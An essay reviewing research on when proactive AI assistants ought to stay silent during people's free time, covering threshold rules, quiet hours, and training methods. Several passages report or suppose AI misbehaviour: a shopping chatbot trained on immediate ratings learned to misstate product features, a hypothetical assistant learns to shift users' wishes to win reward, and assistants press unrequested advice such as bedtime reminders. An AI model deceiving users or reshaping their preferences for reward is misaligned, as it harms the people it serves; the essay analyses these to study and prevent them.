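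These messages are a useful warning to anyone who wants assistants to protect idle time. Claude was recommending rest, and that can be as unwelcome as pushing people to achieve things. A person absorbed in a project at midnight may be having a wonderful time, and an assistant that keeps telling them to go to bed is pressing a goal they never stated.

These interruptions may not do enough good to justify them, since evidence from other products suggests that reminders people can easily dismiss achieve very little. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that when TikTok tested a prompt that appeared after an hour of use, teenagers' average time on the app fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Internal documents show that TikTok judged the tool by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. Reminders that people have to switch on themselves may achieve even less.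 According to KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026), Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use its optional break feature.

Compulsory breaks do more, at least while they last. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) analysed an experiment on Norway's national gambling site, which locked players out after an hour of continuous play and randomly assigned them to lockouts of 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes. Those with longer lockouts also tended to stay away for longer once they were free to return. Most of the effect disappeared when the site went back to 90 seconds for everyone, and the breaks made no difference to how much people staked when they resumed. A lockout may be reasonable for gamblers, who can lose their savings, but it would be hard to justify for someone chatting about medieval castles.

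Better wording and timing might help without compulsion. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* cites experiments in which messages that prompted gamblers to assess their own play, for instance by asking whether they needed to think about a break, had more effect than messages that only gave information. OpenAI's pop-up also includes a question, which counts in its favour.

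*FocusBuddy* (2026) describes a trial of a virtual pet, attached to a water bottle, that prompted 20 people to take breaks from desk work. Eight of them complained about prompts that arrived while they were concentrating. They could skip a prompt, but this made the pet visibly sad, and one participant said this made a ten-minute delay "feel like a penalty". Another ignored two prompts while stuck on a hard problem, then got up to refill the bottle when a third arrived just after they solved it. Participants mostly asked for ways to postpone the prompts, such as a snooze button that didn't make the pet sad. ChatGPT's pop-up could also let people postpone it, and could include a third button for people who never want to see it again.

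## How could an assistant decide when to stay silent?

An assistant that never spoke first wouldn't warn a user on the way to a towpath that the towpath was closed, but if it spoke whenever it might help, it would interrupt constantly. The standard way to decide when to speak comes from *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, still presents it to students as the foundational framework for proactive systems.

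### A threshold for speaking

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a program that read each email as the user opened it and estimated the chance that they wanted to add something to their calendar. The user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Each has some value to the user, and the program should choose between acting and not acting based on which has the higher expected value.

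The rule needs only three quantities. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help. Let *b* be the gain from wanted help, compared with staying silent, and let *c* be the cost of unwanted help. Speaking is better than silence when the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

*pb* > (1 − *p*)*c*

Adding *pc* to both sides gives *p*(*b* + *c*) > *c*, so the assistant should speak only if:

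*p* > *c*/(*b* + *c*)

If *b* is 4 and *c* is 6, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. An assistant that follows the rule will still make mistakes. If all its messages are only just above that threshold, nearly four in ten will be false alarms.

Now suppose that any interruption also spoils the moment, a loss of 2 even when the help is welcome. Wanted help then gains only 2 and unwanted help loses 8, so the threshold rises to 8/10, or 0.8. Horvitz's own example changes only the loss from unwanted help, which is larger when the user is concentrating on another task. Raising *c* to 8 and leaving *b* at 4 would give a threshold of only 0.67. But a person out for a stroll can be glad to hear about the weather and still lose the mood of the walk. If spoiling the moment is a loss of 4, even wanted help gains nothing, and the assistant should stay silent however sure it is that the help is wanted.

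Horvitz also considers asking the user first. A question usually annoys people less than an unwanted action, but it is less useful than doing what they wanted. Suppose asking is worth 3 when the user wants help and −2 when they don't. The assistant should then stay silent when the probability that the user wants help is below 0.4, ask between 0.4 and 0.8, and act above 0.8. But a question also interrupts the user. If the assistant subtracts 2 from the value of both asking and acting for the spoiled moment, silence is best up to 0.8 and acting is best above it. Asking in the moment is then never the best choice, and the assistant would do better to ask beforehand.

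When a user ignored a question from LookOut, the program's animated character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Horvitz found that people wanted more time with a long email before being offered help, so LookOut waited longer to offer it when the email was long.

Users could change the values LookOut used, or set the thresholds themselves. This matters because the rule works with any values, including ones a company chooses for its own benefit. A company that valued each reminder to train at 20 instead of 4 would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.31.

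### When a free moment looks cheap

Research on interruptions usually measures their harm by how busy the person is. This works well in an office, but it rates someone sitting on a bench as ideal to interrupt. If an assistant sets *c* at 1 because the user is doing nothing, and ignores that speaking would spoil the moment, the threshold for speaking falls from 0.6 to 0.2.

Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* that proactive help is generally more burdensome the busier the user is. They suggest that it may be less burdensome during the minutes people spend waiting for an AI agent to finish a task.

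Pu and colleagues first interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten often watched the agent work, which tended to feel like a waste of time. Eleven switched to another work task, and seven used their phones or social media. The researchers then built Sidecar, a side chat that offers decisions to review and ideas to explore during the wait. In a trial with 16 people, participants felt less scattered and thought they made more progress with Sidecar than without it, but their mental workload also rose.

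The inference is reasonable for people at work who want to get on with the task. Pu and colleagues also cite research showing that about 60 per cent of naturally occurring waiting time goes to leisure, and they designed Sidecar to be easy to ignore. One interviewee told them that "not every window of time needs to be filled with a system". On a free Saturday, the same inference would lead an assistant to treat time the user had deliberately left empty as unused.

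Some researchers prefer to study receptivity, or how willing a person is to receive a particular message. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) cites research on phone notifications showing that receptivity depends on what the person is doing, what the message contains, who sent it and how the person has responded before. Someone sitting on a bench may be easy to interrupt but still not want to hear about a half-marathon. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) adds that work on proactive systems often overlooks timing and people's sense of control and consent.

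Some evidence suggests that idle people welcome interruptions. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, interviewed 12 daily users of the Chinese apps Xiaohongshu and Douyin about an assistant that comments on their feed. Nine preferred an assistant that spoke up after several minutes of browsing over one that waited for a request or one that commented after every refresh. They wanted it to take more initiative when they were browsing idly or commuting, and less when they were doing focused research.

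This is a fair warning against assuming that free time always calls for silence. But all 12 participants had complained of repetitive feeds, and they were choosing how an assistant should improve an app they had already opened. Xie and Qi, who list Xiaohongshu email addresses, didn't ask them whether an assistant should interrupt a walk.

### Quiet hours, limits and dials

Many current systems use simple controls alongside or instead of a calculation like Horvitz's. Quiet hours are a common example. Microsoft's *Configure your app settings in Viva Insights* explains how to mute phone notifications after certain hours and all day on chosen days. Snippbot, a configurable agent, holds back messages during quiet hours and delivers them afterwards. An assistant that did this for a protected Saturday would deliver a backlog of suggestions for Saturday on Sunday.

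Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* uses the name "quiet hours" for a different control. If a user opens Claude during hours they have set aside, Claude reminds them, and they can click to continue. This helps users limit their own use, but it doesn't restrict when an assistant may contact them.

The threshold rule applies to each message separately, so it could allow ten messages that each seem worth sending but together ruin an afternoon. Contact limits address this weakness. The sample settings in Riverse's *Proactive Outreach*, a guide to a small open-source agent, allow three messages a day, at least two hours apart. Aimdoc, whose agents contact a business's customers and website visitors, lets the business set how many messages can go unanswered before the agent goes quiet. This rule is considerate because people can turn the agent down without replying.

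Snippbot also has a proactivity setting with five levels. "Silent" allows no suggestions, "Cautious" allows one a day, "Balanced" three and "Eager" five, while "Aggressive" has no limit. This setting is easy to understand but, like Muse's, it applies to every part of a user's life at once.

Controls can also be too narrow. In *I've Heard the Future of Consumer AI*, Selland (2026) describes how Apple's Workout Buddy began praising him through his earphones at the gym. He had apparently agreed to it while clicking through an update. It took him several workouts to find the off switch, and he then had to turn the feature off separately for each type of exercise. One switch for everything, with exceptions he could add later, would have served him better.

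An assistant can also wait before speaking, and offer an observation instead of an instruction. Xie and Qi's system, RED-REC, shows a small button after the user has scrolled past about 20 items. If the user taps it, RED-REC might point out that their feed is about 75 per cent food and fashion and suggest a few other directions. In a laboratory study with 28 people, those using RED-REC explored an average of 7.4 content categories, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start a chat themselves.

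More exploration doesn't necessarily make for a better evening, but the button is a good idea because the assistant stays silent until the user taps it. The wording protects the user less, since "You have been sitting here for forty minutes" is also an observation.

In *Proactive AI*, Yang (2026) worries that an assistant could choose silence every time and never get back in touch. Yang's design lets the user turn on a deadline for silence. Once it passes, the assistant must send something at its next opportunity, unless that would break quiet hours or contact limits. A deadline suits someone who has asked for a weekly check-in about their thesis, but anyone else would get a message only because the assistant had been quiet for a while, even if they were enjoying the silence.

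Yang's other proposal is more useful for free time. The assistant rechecks every planned message against the latest facts before sending it. If the user's interview has been cancelled, for example, it drops the good-luck message it had prepared. Yang illustrates both ideas only with a prototype and an example conversation, so it is still unclear how people would feel about living with them.

### Silence in code and silence in a prompt

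A user can set silence in advance, or a model can choose it each time. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, allows both. By default, it runs its model every 30 minutes to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with a fixed code word and the software sends the user nothing. The user can also limit these checks to certain hours. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a similar code word for its own agent.

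OpenClaw's default instructions also tell the model not to infer or repeat old tasks from earlier chats, which is sensible but works only if the model obeys. In *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) inspected the code of twelve open-source agents and components and found that some limits are enforced by code while others depend on the model. An assistant called Sentient holds notifications during quiet hours whatever its model decides. GAIA tells its model to stop without notifying the user if a background task started by mistake, but no code enforces this. In a companion program called dylan-heartbeat, the model must write a special marker to stay silent, and anything else it writes goes to the user's phone.

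These systems also differ in how they respond when a user says no. The companion N.E.K.O waits longer before it next invites the user to play a game. The assistant Leon uses a model to check whether the reply was really a refusal and, if so, makes similar suggestions less often. Miru, another companion, records the user's responses in its notes on their relationship. Feng and colleagues read the code without running it, so they show how these systems are designed to behave, not how often they succeed.

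Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, give a strong reason not to rely on a model's memory to decide when to stay silent. They simulated four users, each with 14 kinds of preference about how an assistant should behave, such as how often it should make contact. The preferences could differ between work and personal life. After 99 sessions over four simulated months, agents with the best memory system chose the right setting 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 49.6 per cent for agents with no memory and 45.2 per cent for random choice. Agents that were told the preference chose correctly at least 96 per cent of the time.

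In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All four memory systems stored the objection, but three failed to retrieve it when it mattered, and the agent kept choosing a high level of contact. Even the best memory system often applied work preferences to personal life and personal preferences to work. Li and colleagues based their users on television characters, so the exact figures may not apply to real people. Still, an instruction such as "not on Saturdays" belongs in a setting that the software checks every time.

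Settings can't anticipate every situation, such as a funeral, so a model should still be able to choose silence. The safest arrangement is for the user to limit how much the model may intervene, and for the model to do less when that seems appropriate. *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (Khan, Ali and Huang, 2026) presents a system called SpotMe that works this way. It watches the screen, listens to speech and tracks the mouse, then stays silent, asks or assists. The user chooses how far it may go, and the software enforces the choice.

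Sixteen people used SpotMe to explore public data on fatal police use of force. Afterward, seven said they would let it assist directly, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it to stay silent, and three said it depended on the situation. One of the two who chose silence still wanted it to step in if they were completely misreading the data. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day study of programmers, also found that preferences varied widely, so no single default is likely to please everyone.

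SpotMe also logs the moments when it decided not to speak. Some participants had mistaken its silence for slowness before they saw the log, and all 16 agreed that the log helped them understand its decisions. But on a free Saturday, such a log would list things the user could have been doing. LookOut's manual mode was more discreet. It could put a small red tick on its icon when it would have acted, and it showed the details only if the user pointed at the icon.

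### Asking once, and letting goals lapse

The assistant has less to guess if it stores each goal together with limits on when to mention it. When a user says they want to run a half-marathon, it can ask, "Should I bring this up only on weekdays?" If the user says yes, the software can block messages about the race on weekends. One such question per goal is probably enough, since a long questionnaire would take up some of the user's free time.

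Goals should also have an end date. GAIA's memory separates lasting facts from temporary ones that expire. GAIA also instructs its model to act unprompted only on explicit reminders and tracked tasks, not on intentions the user merely mentioned. Under that rule, a remark in March about reading more Russian novels would never lead to a reading list in July. Riverse follows up on an event, such as a job interview, after a day, and its settings include a seven-day maximum age for these follow-ups.

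The half-marathon goal could end on race day. Learning Spanish has no natural end, so that goal might lapse if the user neither practises nor mentions it for three months. But someone who has stopped mentioning Spanish may need a push, so the assistant could ask once whether to keep the goal, preferably when the user is already using the assistant for something else. If they don't answer, it could drop the goal. A user who still cares can restore it with one sentence. Goals the assistant inferred should lapse much sooner, because the user never agreed to them.

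### Designing less

Some designers have long argued that technology should demand less of people. In the 1990s, Mark Weiser and John Seely Brown called for "calm technology", which keeps information at the edge of attention until someone needs it. Pu and colleagues drew on this idea for Sidecar. Lars Hallnäs and Johan Redström went further in *Slow Technology* (2001), proposing technology designed for reflection and mental rest rather than efficiency.

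William Odom and colleagues tested Photobox, a wooden chest that printed a few of its owner's old photographs each month at times the owner couldn't control. Three households kept one for 14 months. Some people found it frustrating at first but came to accept its pace. An assistant designed this way might play the user an old recording of their guitar playing once or twice a year, and otherwise say nothing about music.

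Eric Baumer and Six Silberman argued in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* (2011) that designers should sometimes build nothing. They suggested asking whether something simpler would work as well, whether the technology might cause more trouble than it removes, and whether it solves the real problem or only a version of it that a computer can handle.

A feature that detects leisure in order to protect it does badly on all three questions. Leaving the phone in a drawer may work just as well. The detector would have to monitor the person constantly. It would also replace the question of how someone wants to spend a Saturday with the easier question of which minutes to label "leisure".

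### Watching for leisure

An assistant that stays silent whenever it recognises leisure has to monitor the user to detect it, and would end up knowing most about the parts of life it was supposed to leave alone. It needs the user's location to distinguish a walk from a trip to the station, and a microphone to know that they are playing the guitar. It might have to read their messages to tell whether they are resting or miserable.

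Even then, the assistant would often be wrong. *ProAgent* (2025) describes a system that senses what is happening around a person in daily life and offers help. After a study with 20 participants, its designers concluded that such systems must learn to distinguish real interest from incidental cues. Participants in Khan and colleagues' study could see what SpotMe had sensed, but some still couldn't tell how it had reached its conclusions. One asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" Leisure is even harder to judge, because the same walk can be goal-free one day and exercise the next.

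Being watched can also change what people do. One of Khan and colleagues' participants deliberately highlighted text because SpotMe tracked clicks. Similarly, a walker might learn to dawdle in a way their phone would classify as a stroll.

Participants in that study could leave all of SpotMe's sensors on while letting it speak less, which might suggest that people mind interruptions more than observation. But the participants were looking at public data on a researcher's computer, so the sensors revealed little about their own lives.

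Processing data on the user's device would reduce the risk of leaks, and *Proactive Computing* (2026) places such designs at the low-risk end of its scale. But the user may still feel watched. One woman interviewed by Feng and colleagues regarded her AI companion as a partner and wanted to look her best in front of it, so she said she would probably refuse even a camera that kept everything on her own device. Most people don't see an assistant that way, but some would sing less freely if they knew it was listening. A record of someone's idle hours is also commercially valuable. Selland warns that shopping assistants may work out when people are "available" for a live offer.

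Simple rules need much less information than inferences from sensor data. "Nothing on Saturdays unless it's urgent" requires a clock and a short list of what counts as urgent. The rule will sometimes block a message the user would have liked on Saturday, or allow one that spoils a free Tuesday. But the user can predict these mistakes and change the rule, whereas a wrong inference is hard to notice or correct. People who work irregular shifts can't name their free days in advance, so they might prefer to share a calendar or press a button that says "leave me alone until tonight".

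The assistant can avoid most of the detection problem by making silence the default and looking for reasons to speak. It can learn about a frost or a product recall without monitoring the user, and it doesn't need to know whether they are strolling or late for a train. But the user will miss some welcome surprises. The student in Taiwan might not have received his tip about train tickets unless he had asked for travel suggestions.

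### The rule on a Saturday in June

The table applies the threshold rule to the user who wandered about town, played the guitar and scrolled through videos. They had told the assistant that they just liked playing the guitar, but had said nothing about Saturdays. The values are invented. If *s* is the harm of spoiling the moment, the threshold is (*c* + *s*)/(*b* + *c*).

| Message | *p* | *b* | *c* | *s* | Threshold | Decision |
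|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weather is ideal for a long run (during the walk) | 0.3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | Stay silent |
| Try these chord exercises (during a song) | 0.05 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1.14 | Stay silent |
| Watch these videos in Spanish instead (while scrolling) | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | Stay silent |
| You have missed four long runs (during the walk) | 0.7 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0.53 | Worth saying, but better later |
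| You have missed four long runs (when the user next opens the assistant) | 0.7 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 0.4 | Speak |

The first decision doesn't depend on the exact values. With the other values unchanged, the assistant should interrupt the walk only if a reminder about the weather were worth more than 20, five times the value in the table. The threshold for the chord exercises is above 1, so no level of confidence would justify offering them.

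The scrolling case is harder to decide, since the user can easily return to a feed and may regret the afternoon. But an interruption at a random moment would probably be unwelcome, and even a user who wanted to stop might not want a reminder about Spanish. If they had said in January that they wanted help to stop scrolling, *p* could rise to 0.7 for a message about scrolling, and the assistant should send it.

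The missed runs are worth mentioning because the race is in September and the user may not have noticed how far behind they are. Mentioning them during the walk passes the threshold, but waiting until the user opens the assistant avoids spoiling the walk and loses almost nothing, since the user doesn't need to make up the four long runs that afternoon. If the user had agreed in January to hear about the race only on weekdays, the assistant could skip this calculation and wait until Monday.

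## How could restraint be trained?

The threshold rule requires a number for how much harm an interruption does. Developers could set it by hand, but modern assistants learn most of their behaviour in training, so training would also have to account for the harm of spoiling a walk.

A developer first trains a language model to predict text, then fine-tunes it by training it further on examples of good replies. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, each reply gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores often come from a second model, the reward model, which is trained on people's ratings to predict what they tend to prefer.

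Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When2Speak* that this kind of training assumes a response is always warranted. A user can give a thumbs down to a reminder that interrupts a song, but if the assistant sends nothing, the user has no message to rate and doesn't know that it held anything back.

### A reward that favours talking

Suppose a developer rewards an assistant according to what users do with its suggestions. An accepted suggestion earns 1, a dismissed one costs 0.2, and silence earns 0. If users accept a quarter of the suggestions, speaking earns on average:

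0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.10

Speaking gets a higher average reward than silence, so a model that can't tell good moments from bad ones will learn to speak every time, even though users dismiss three suggestions out of four. Even a model that can tell them apart will speak whenever the chance of acceptance is above one in six.

Suppose the developer also subtracts 0.2 for the time spoilt by every suggestion, welcome or not. Speaking then has a value of −0.10, and it is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above one in three. The users behave the same way in both cases, but their clicks don't record the spoilt time.

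The value of 1 for an accepted suggestion may also be too high. Someone who goes for a run instead of a stroll gains only the difference in value between the two, which on some Saturdays is zero.

Some researchers do include a penalty for interrupting. The objective in *PASK* (2026), a design for a proactive assistant, is the value of the help minus this penalty, added up over time, but somebody still has to choose how heavily to weight the penalty.

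The closest real test of the example is in *Pulse* (Zhuang, Liang and Ren, 2026), which is unrelated to OpenAI's product of that name. The researchers trained a small model to watch another AI agent carry out tasks such as booking a hotel. The small model remembers the user's preferences and can stay silent, add a note or interrupt. A correct choice earned 1, even if that choice was to stay silent. In one version a wrong interruption earned 0, like any other mistake, and in the other it earned −1. The table shows how often the model interrupted. The last two columns are calculated from the success rates reported in the paper.

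| Training | Interruptions | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 494 | 371 | 123 |
| Wrong interruption earns 0 | 557 | 381 | 176 |
| Wrong interruption earns −1 | 346 | 281 | 65 |

Training without the penalty made the model interrupt more often. Training with the penalty led to 63 per cent fewer wrong interruptions than training without it, but also about a quarter fewer correct ones. The other agent's score on one set of tasks still rose slightly, from 69.2 to 71.9 per cent.

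This is encouraging, but the model was interrupting software, and interrupting a person can also spoil their mood. Zhuang and colleagues could also label an interruption as right or wrong by checking whether the agent's next step conflicted with something the user had asked for. In one wrong interruption, the model stopped the agent from writing in the note-taking app the user had named, because the user normally preferred a different one. It is much harder to judge whether an assistant was wrong to mention the long term halfway through a user's walk.

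### Learning when people want help

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early way to score an assistant for staying silent. The researchers took sequences of everyday events, such as a person switching between programs, and had language models propose tasks that an assistant might offer to do. Three people judged each proposal. If nothing suggested that the person wanted help, the judges could reject every proposal, and silence then counted as the right answer. Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on these judgements and fine-tuned two small language models on 6,790 simulated events.

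After this training, false alarms fell from 62 to about 50 per cent of one model's suggestions and from 56 to about 50 per cent of the other's. When the reward model instead gave GPT-4o-mini feedback on its drafts, false alarms fell from 65 to 36 per cent, but the share of wanted help it provided also fell, from 100 to 55 per cent. Lu and colleagues noticed that models tended to offer fewer suggestions once they received feedback.

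Those models are long out of date, but newer ones can also become too quiet. Nama and colleagues trained models to take part in group conversations, using more than 215,000 examples and a special symbol for saying nothing. Silence was correct in most of the examples, and the fine-tuned models missed about half of the moments when they should have spoken. Reinforcement learning that weighted speaking at the wrong time differently from staying silent at the wrong time reduced this to about a fifth. So developers can move a model towards speech or silence fairly easily, but they need a good source of judgements about which one people want.

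One way to train restraint is to use the reactions of simulated people. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* used GPT-4.1 to invent a week of activities for each of 1,000 fictional Americans and to react, in character, to an assistant's suggestions. After a small model was trained on about 100,000 of these reactions, it agreed with the simulated users about whether to speak 82 per cent of the time, up from 14 per cent before training.

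The score depended heavily on which model simulated the users, though. After further adaptation to individual users, the assistant agreed with users simulated by GPT-4.1 about 88 per cent of the time, but with those simulated by Llama-3.1-70B only 40 per cent. The simulated weeks also contained too little leisure, and none of the eight activity categories covered doing nothing. Work and productivity made up 24 per cent of activities, against 6.5 per cent for comparable real Americans, while entertainment made up 10 per cent instead of 17.

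The assistant in that study keeps learning from each user. If the user rejects or ignores a suggestion, the software adjusts the model's internal activity to make similar behaviour less likely. The adjustment fades unless recent feedback supports it, so that old preferences don't last for ever. But silence gets no feedback, so once the assistant has learned to keep quiet on Saturdays, only complaints about its timing on other days can sustain the adjustment. Without such complaints, the assistant will drift back towards what the average user wants and start sending messages again.

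Thirty-four real people also compared pairs of responses to everyday situations, and they preferred the personalised one 62 per cent of the time. The situations came from illustrated stories about someone else's day, so the participants did not experience any interruptions themselves.

It may also help to predict separately whether a person needs help and whether they would accept it now, as *PRISM* (2026) proposes. The user who has missed four long runs may need to hear about them but not want to during a walk.

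*Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) separates preparing help from delivering it. Its system, ProAct, works in the software's idle time between a user's messages. It predicts what the user will ask for next and gathers the material. It can then send the result at once, queue it for a later reply or store it silently. In 200 invented scenarios with a simulated user, ProAct cut the number of turns needed to cover the essential points by 14.8 per cent.

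On the Saturday in June, such an assistant could rework the training plan while the user was out walking and say nothing until they next asked about the race. This seems to me the most useful idea in this group, because the user gets help without being interrupted. But ProAct's default settings let it interrupt someone even when it estimates that doing so will do slightly more harm than good. It subtracts the harm of interrupting from the value of the message, adds 50, and allows a notification if the result is above 40. Hu and colleagues set these numbers by hand, and they accept that a real product would need user controls and limits on how often it sends messages.

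### Asking again on Sunday

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings from simulated customers. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the customers' purchases suited them less and less. The chatbot had learned to make products sound better than they were, for instance by claiming that a television had 8K resolution when it didn't.

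Their remedy is to simulate what happens after the purchase and collect the rating only then. The simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about the product, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising false hopes. Liang and colleagues then compared the two kinds of chatbot with 200 real participants. Immediate ratings were almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 for the ordinary chatbot and 3.69 for the one trained on hindsight. Once buyers found out whether the product met their requirements, the ordinary chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate was 64 per cent with the ordinary chatbot and 23 per cent with the other.

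Applied to free time, this would mean asking the user on Sunday whether they were glad of Saturday's reminder. Their answer is better evidence than their reaction on Saturday, because someone might tap "yes" to a run out of guilt and wish the next day that they had stayed in town, or might grumble at the reminder and be pleased later.

However, a user who got no reminder on Saturday can't say on Sunday whether they would have liked one, just as participants in the experiment who bought nothing learned nothing new before giving their second rating. To find out whether reminders help, a developer could, with users' permission, have the assistant hold back at random on some Saturdays and ask everyone the next day how the afternoon had gone. The average difference between Saturdays with and without messages would show the messages' effect, including harm that nobody had thought to complain about.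 With enough users, each person would need to answer only a few times a year, which matters because frequent ratings can spoil leisure too.

Another option is for the assistant to predict what will happen if it stays silent. *See, Foresee, Act* (2026) describes a shop assistant that forecasts how a customer will respond to each of five options, including holding back. Neither paper deals with an afternoon off. A simulator that treated walks as empty time would also produce poor hindsight, even if the assistant were honest.

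### Principles and character

A company can also write down how it wants a model to behave and have another model rate its replies. Constitutional AI works roughly this way. A language model judges and revises replies, and the results train the reward model. Character training applies the same approach to broad traits, such as curiosity or warmth.

Written principles are attractive for leisure because a sentence can express distinctions that a click can't. A principle might read: "If nobody has asked, and the person seems to be doing something for its own sake, send nothing unless waiting would make them lose something they care about." On Saturday, that would rule out the chord exercises but allow a warning about a closed towpath.

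This only works if the developer includes an empty message among the options the judge compares, and if the judge sometimes chooses it. Lu and colleagues tested language models as stand-ins for their human judges. GPT-4o accepted every suggestion in the test that people had rejected as unnecessary. Today's models may well be better judges, but a developer should check this before relying on one.

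Nobody seems to have published a test of whether character training or a document like Claude's constitution makes an assistant interrupt people's free time less.

### Optimising less hard

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have long worried about rewards that leave something out. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market whether or not it causes a crash. One response is to limit how hard the system pursues the reward, as in the "quantilizer" that MIRI's Jessica Taylor proposed in 2015.

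A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which is a set of actions with the probability that some trusted source would take each one. It ranks the actions by expected reward and keeps the top fraction, *q*. Then it picks from that fraction at random, in proportion to the original probabilities. In the definition given by *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an action above the cut-off has its base probability *P* divided by *q*, so for every action:

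Probability of choosing it ≤ *P*/*q*

If the trusted source would do something harmful once in 1,000 times and *q* is 0.1, the quantilizer will do it at most once in 100. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it.

Suppose the base distribution is the behaviour of a considerate friend, who would speak up at 5 of every 100 moments on a free Saturday, and the reward wrongly ranks every message above silence. An ordinary optimiser would speak at all 100 moments. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 would choose at random from the top 50, of which five are messages, so it would speak 10 per cent of the time. With *q* at 0.1 it would speak half the time, and with *q* at 0.05 it would always speak.

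The protection therefore depends on the friend. *Embedded Agency* asks where trusted distributions would come from. For a proactive assistant, the easiest source would be the logs of existing assistants. If those assistants speak at half of all moments, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 could speak every time.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows the same weakness in a small mathematical model. A method that tightly limited how far the system could change raised the true value from 0.31 to 0.60 when the reward overrated bad outputs that were initially rare. The same kind of method lowered the true value to 0.04 when the reward overrated a bad output that was already common.

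Ordinary reinforcement learning already includes a milder limit, a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier behaviour. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results get further from the ideal as this penalty shrinks and the errors in the reward grow. But the earlier model usually answers everything, so the penalty discourages the assistant from staying silent.

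*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that optimising less strongly is worthwhile, because it would make a system worse at everything. That objection is serious for an assistant that books flights, but much weaker on a user's free Saturday, when doing a mediocre job of advancing their goals does them very little harm. Still, quantilizers, which are designed to optimise less strongly, remain mostly theoretical, and there seems to be no published attempt to use one to decide when an assistant should speak.

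### Penalties for side effects

Another proposal is to penalize changes that the task didn't require. The usual example is a cleaning robot that breaks a vase because nobody told it not to. In one version, the penalty depends on how much the results of the system's action would differ from the results of doing nothing.

Penalizing an assistant for the changes it causes suits free time unusually well, because doing nothing incurs no penalty. The assistant would need a positive reason to disturb a user's free afternoon. But it is hard to decide what counts as a change. A text about an upcoming half-marathon moves no objects and closes off no options, so a penalty based on physical changes would add almost no deterrent. The damage is to the user's mood, which the assistant can't measure without watching them closely.

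A penalty broad enough to cover moods would also discourage useful messages. For example, telling the user about the four missed runs is supposed to change how they spend the summer. The developer would have to exempt changes the user had asked for, but working out what the user had asked for was the original problem. Researchers have tried side-effect penalties mainly in simple simulated worlds.

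### Penalties for changing what people want

In the reward example, speaking was worth −0.10 once the developer counted the spoilt time. But suppose ten Saturdays of messages about training made the user feel that free Saturdays were for training, and acceptance rose from 25 to 40 per cent. Each message would then be worth:

0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.08

With one message a week, the assistant would lose 1 point over the first ten weeks and gain about 3.4 over the other 42. An assistant trained to earn the most reward over a year could learn to do this without anyone intending it, because the reward is for acceptance and changing the user is one way to get it.

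*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll et al., 2022) used simulated users to compare recommender systems with and without a penalty for shifting users' preferences. The system without the penalty scored higher when judged by what users wanted at the time, 7.49 against 5.28, largely because it had changed what they wanted. It scored −0.08 against the penalised system's 6.21 when judged by what the same users had wanted at the start.

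Penalising every change in what a user wants would be a mistake, since people are allowed to fall in love with running. Carroll and colleagues also judged the systems by the preferences users would have developed if the recommendations had been random, and the penalised system again scored higher, at 4.57 against −1.09. An assistant could similarly be judged by what the user would want in September if it had never raised the subject. The random silences would help estimate this, because users who had heard less about running would show how far people's wishes drift by themselves. This is the method I would most like to see tried on a proactive assistant, though the evidence so far comes from simulated users of recommender systems.

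An easier safeguard is to train the assistant on short-term outcomes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes training in which outcomes after a set time don't affect the model, and an overseer's approval stands in for longer-term judgement. Training an assistant on one Saturday at a time would give it no incentive to accept ten weeks of losses for a later gain.

Short-sighted training conflicts with using hindsight, though. A rating given a day later can reflect consequences that an immediate rating misses, but waiting months gives the assistant more time to influence the rating. A delay of a day or two is probably a sensible compromise for messages about leisure.

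### Ways for restraint to go wrong

The simplest way this training can fail is by making the assistant passive. If the penalty for interrupting is large and the model can't judge the moment well, staying silent is always the safest choice. The assistant would then never mention the four missed runs, and the user wouldn't find out until September. A developer who counted only false alarms would think the assistant was working very well.

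An assistant can also learn to urge users to rest. If raters like replies that show respect for leisure, they would approve of "You've earned this afternoon, enjoy it!", even though the message would make the user's phone buzz halfway through a song. Claude's habit of telling people to go to bed may or may not have started this way, but it shows how irritating the result can be. The remedy is to penalize every unrequested message equally for interrupting the user's time, however kind its contents.

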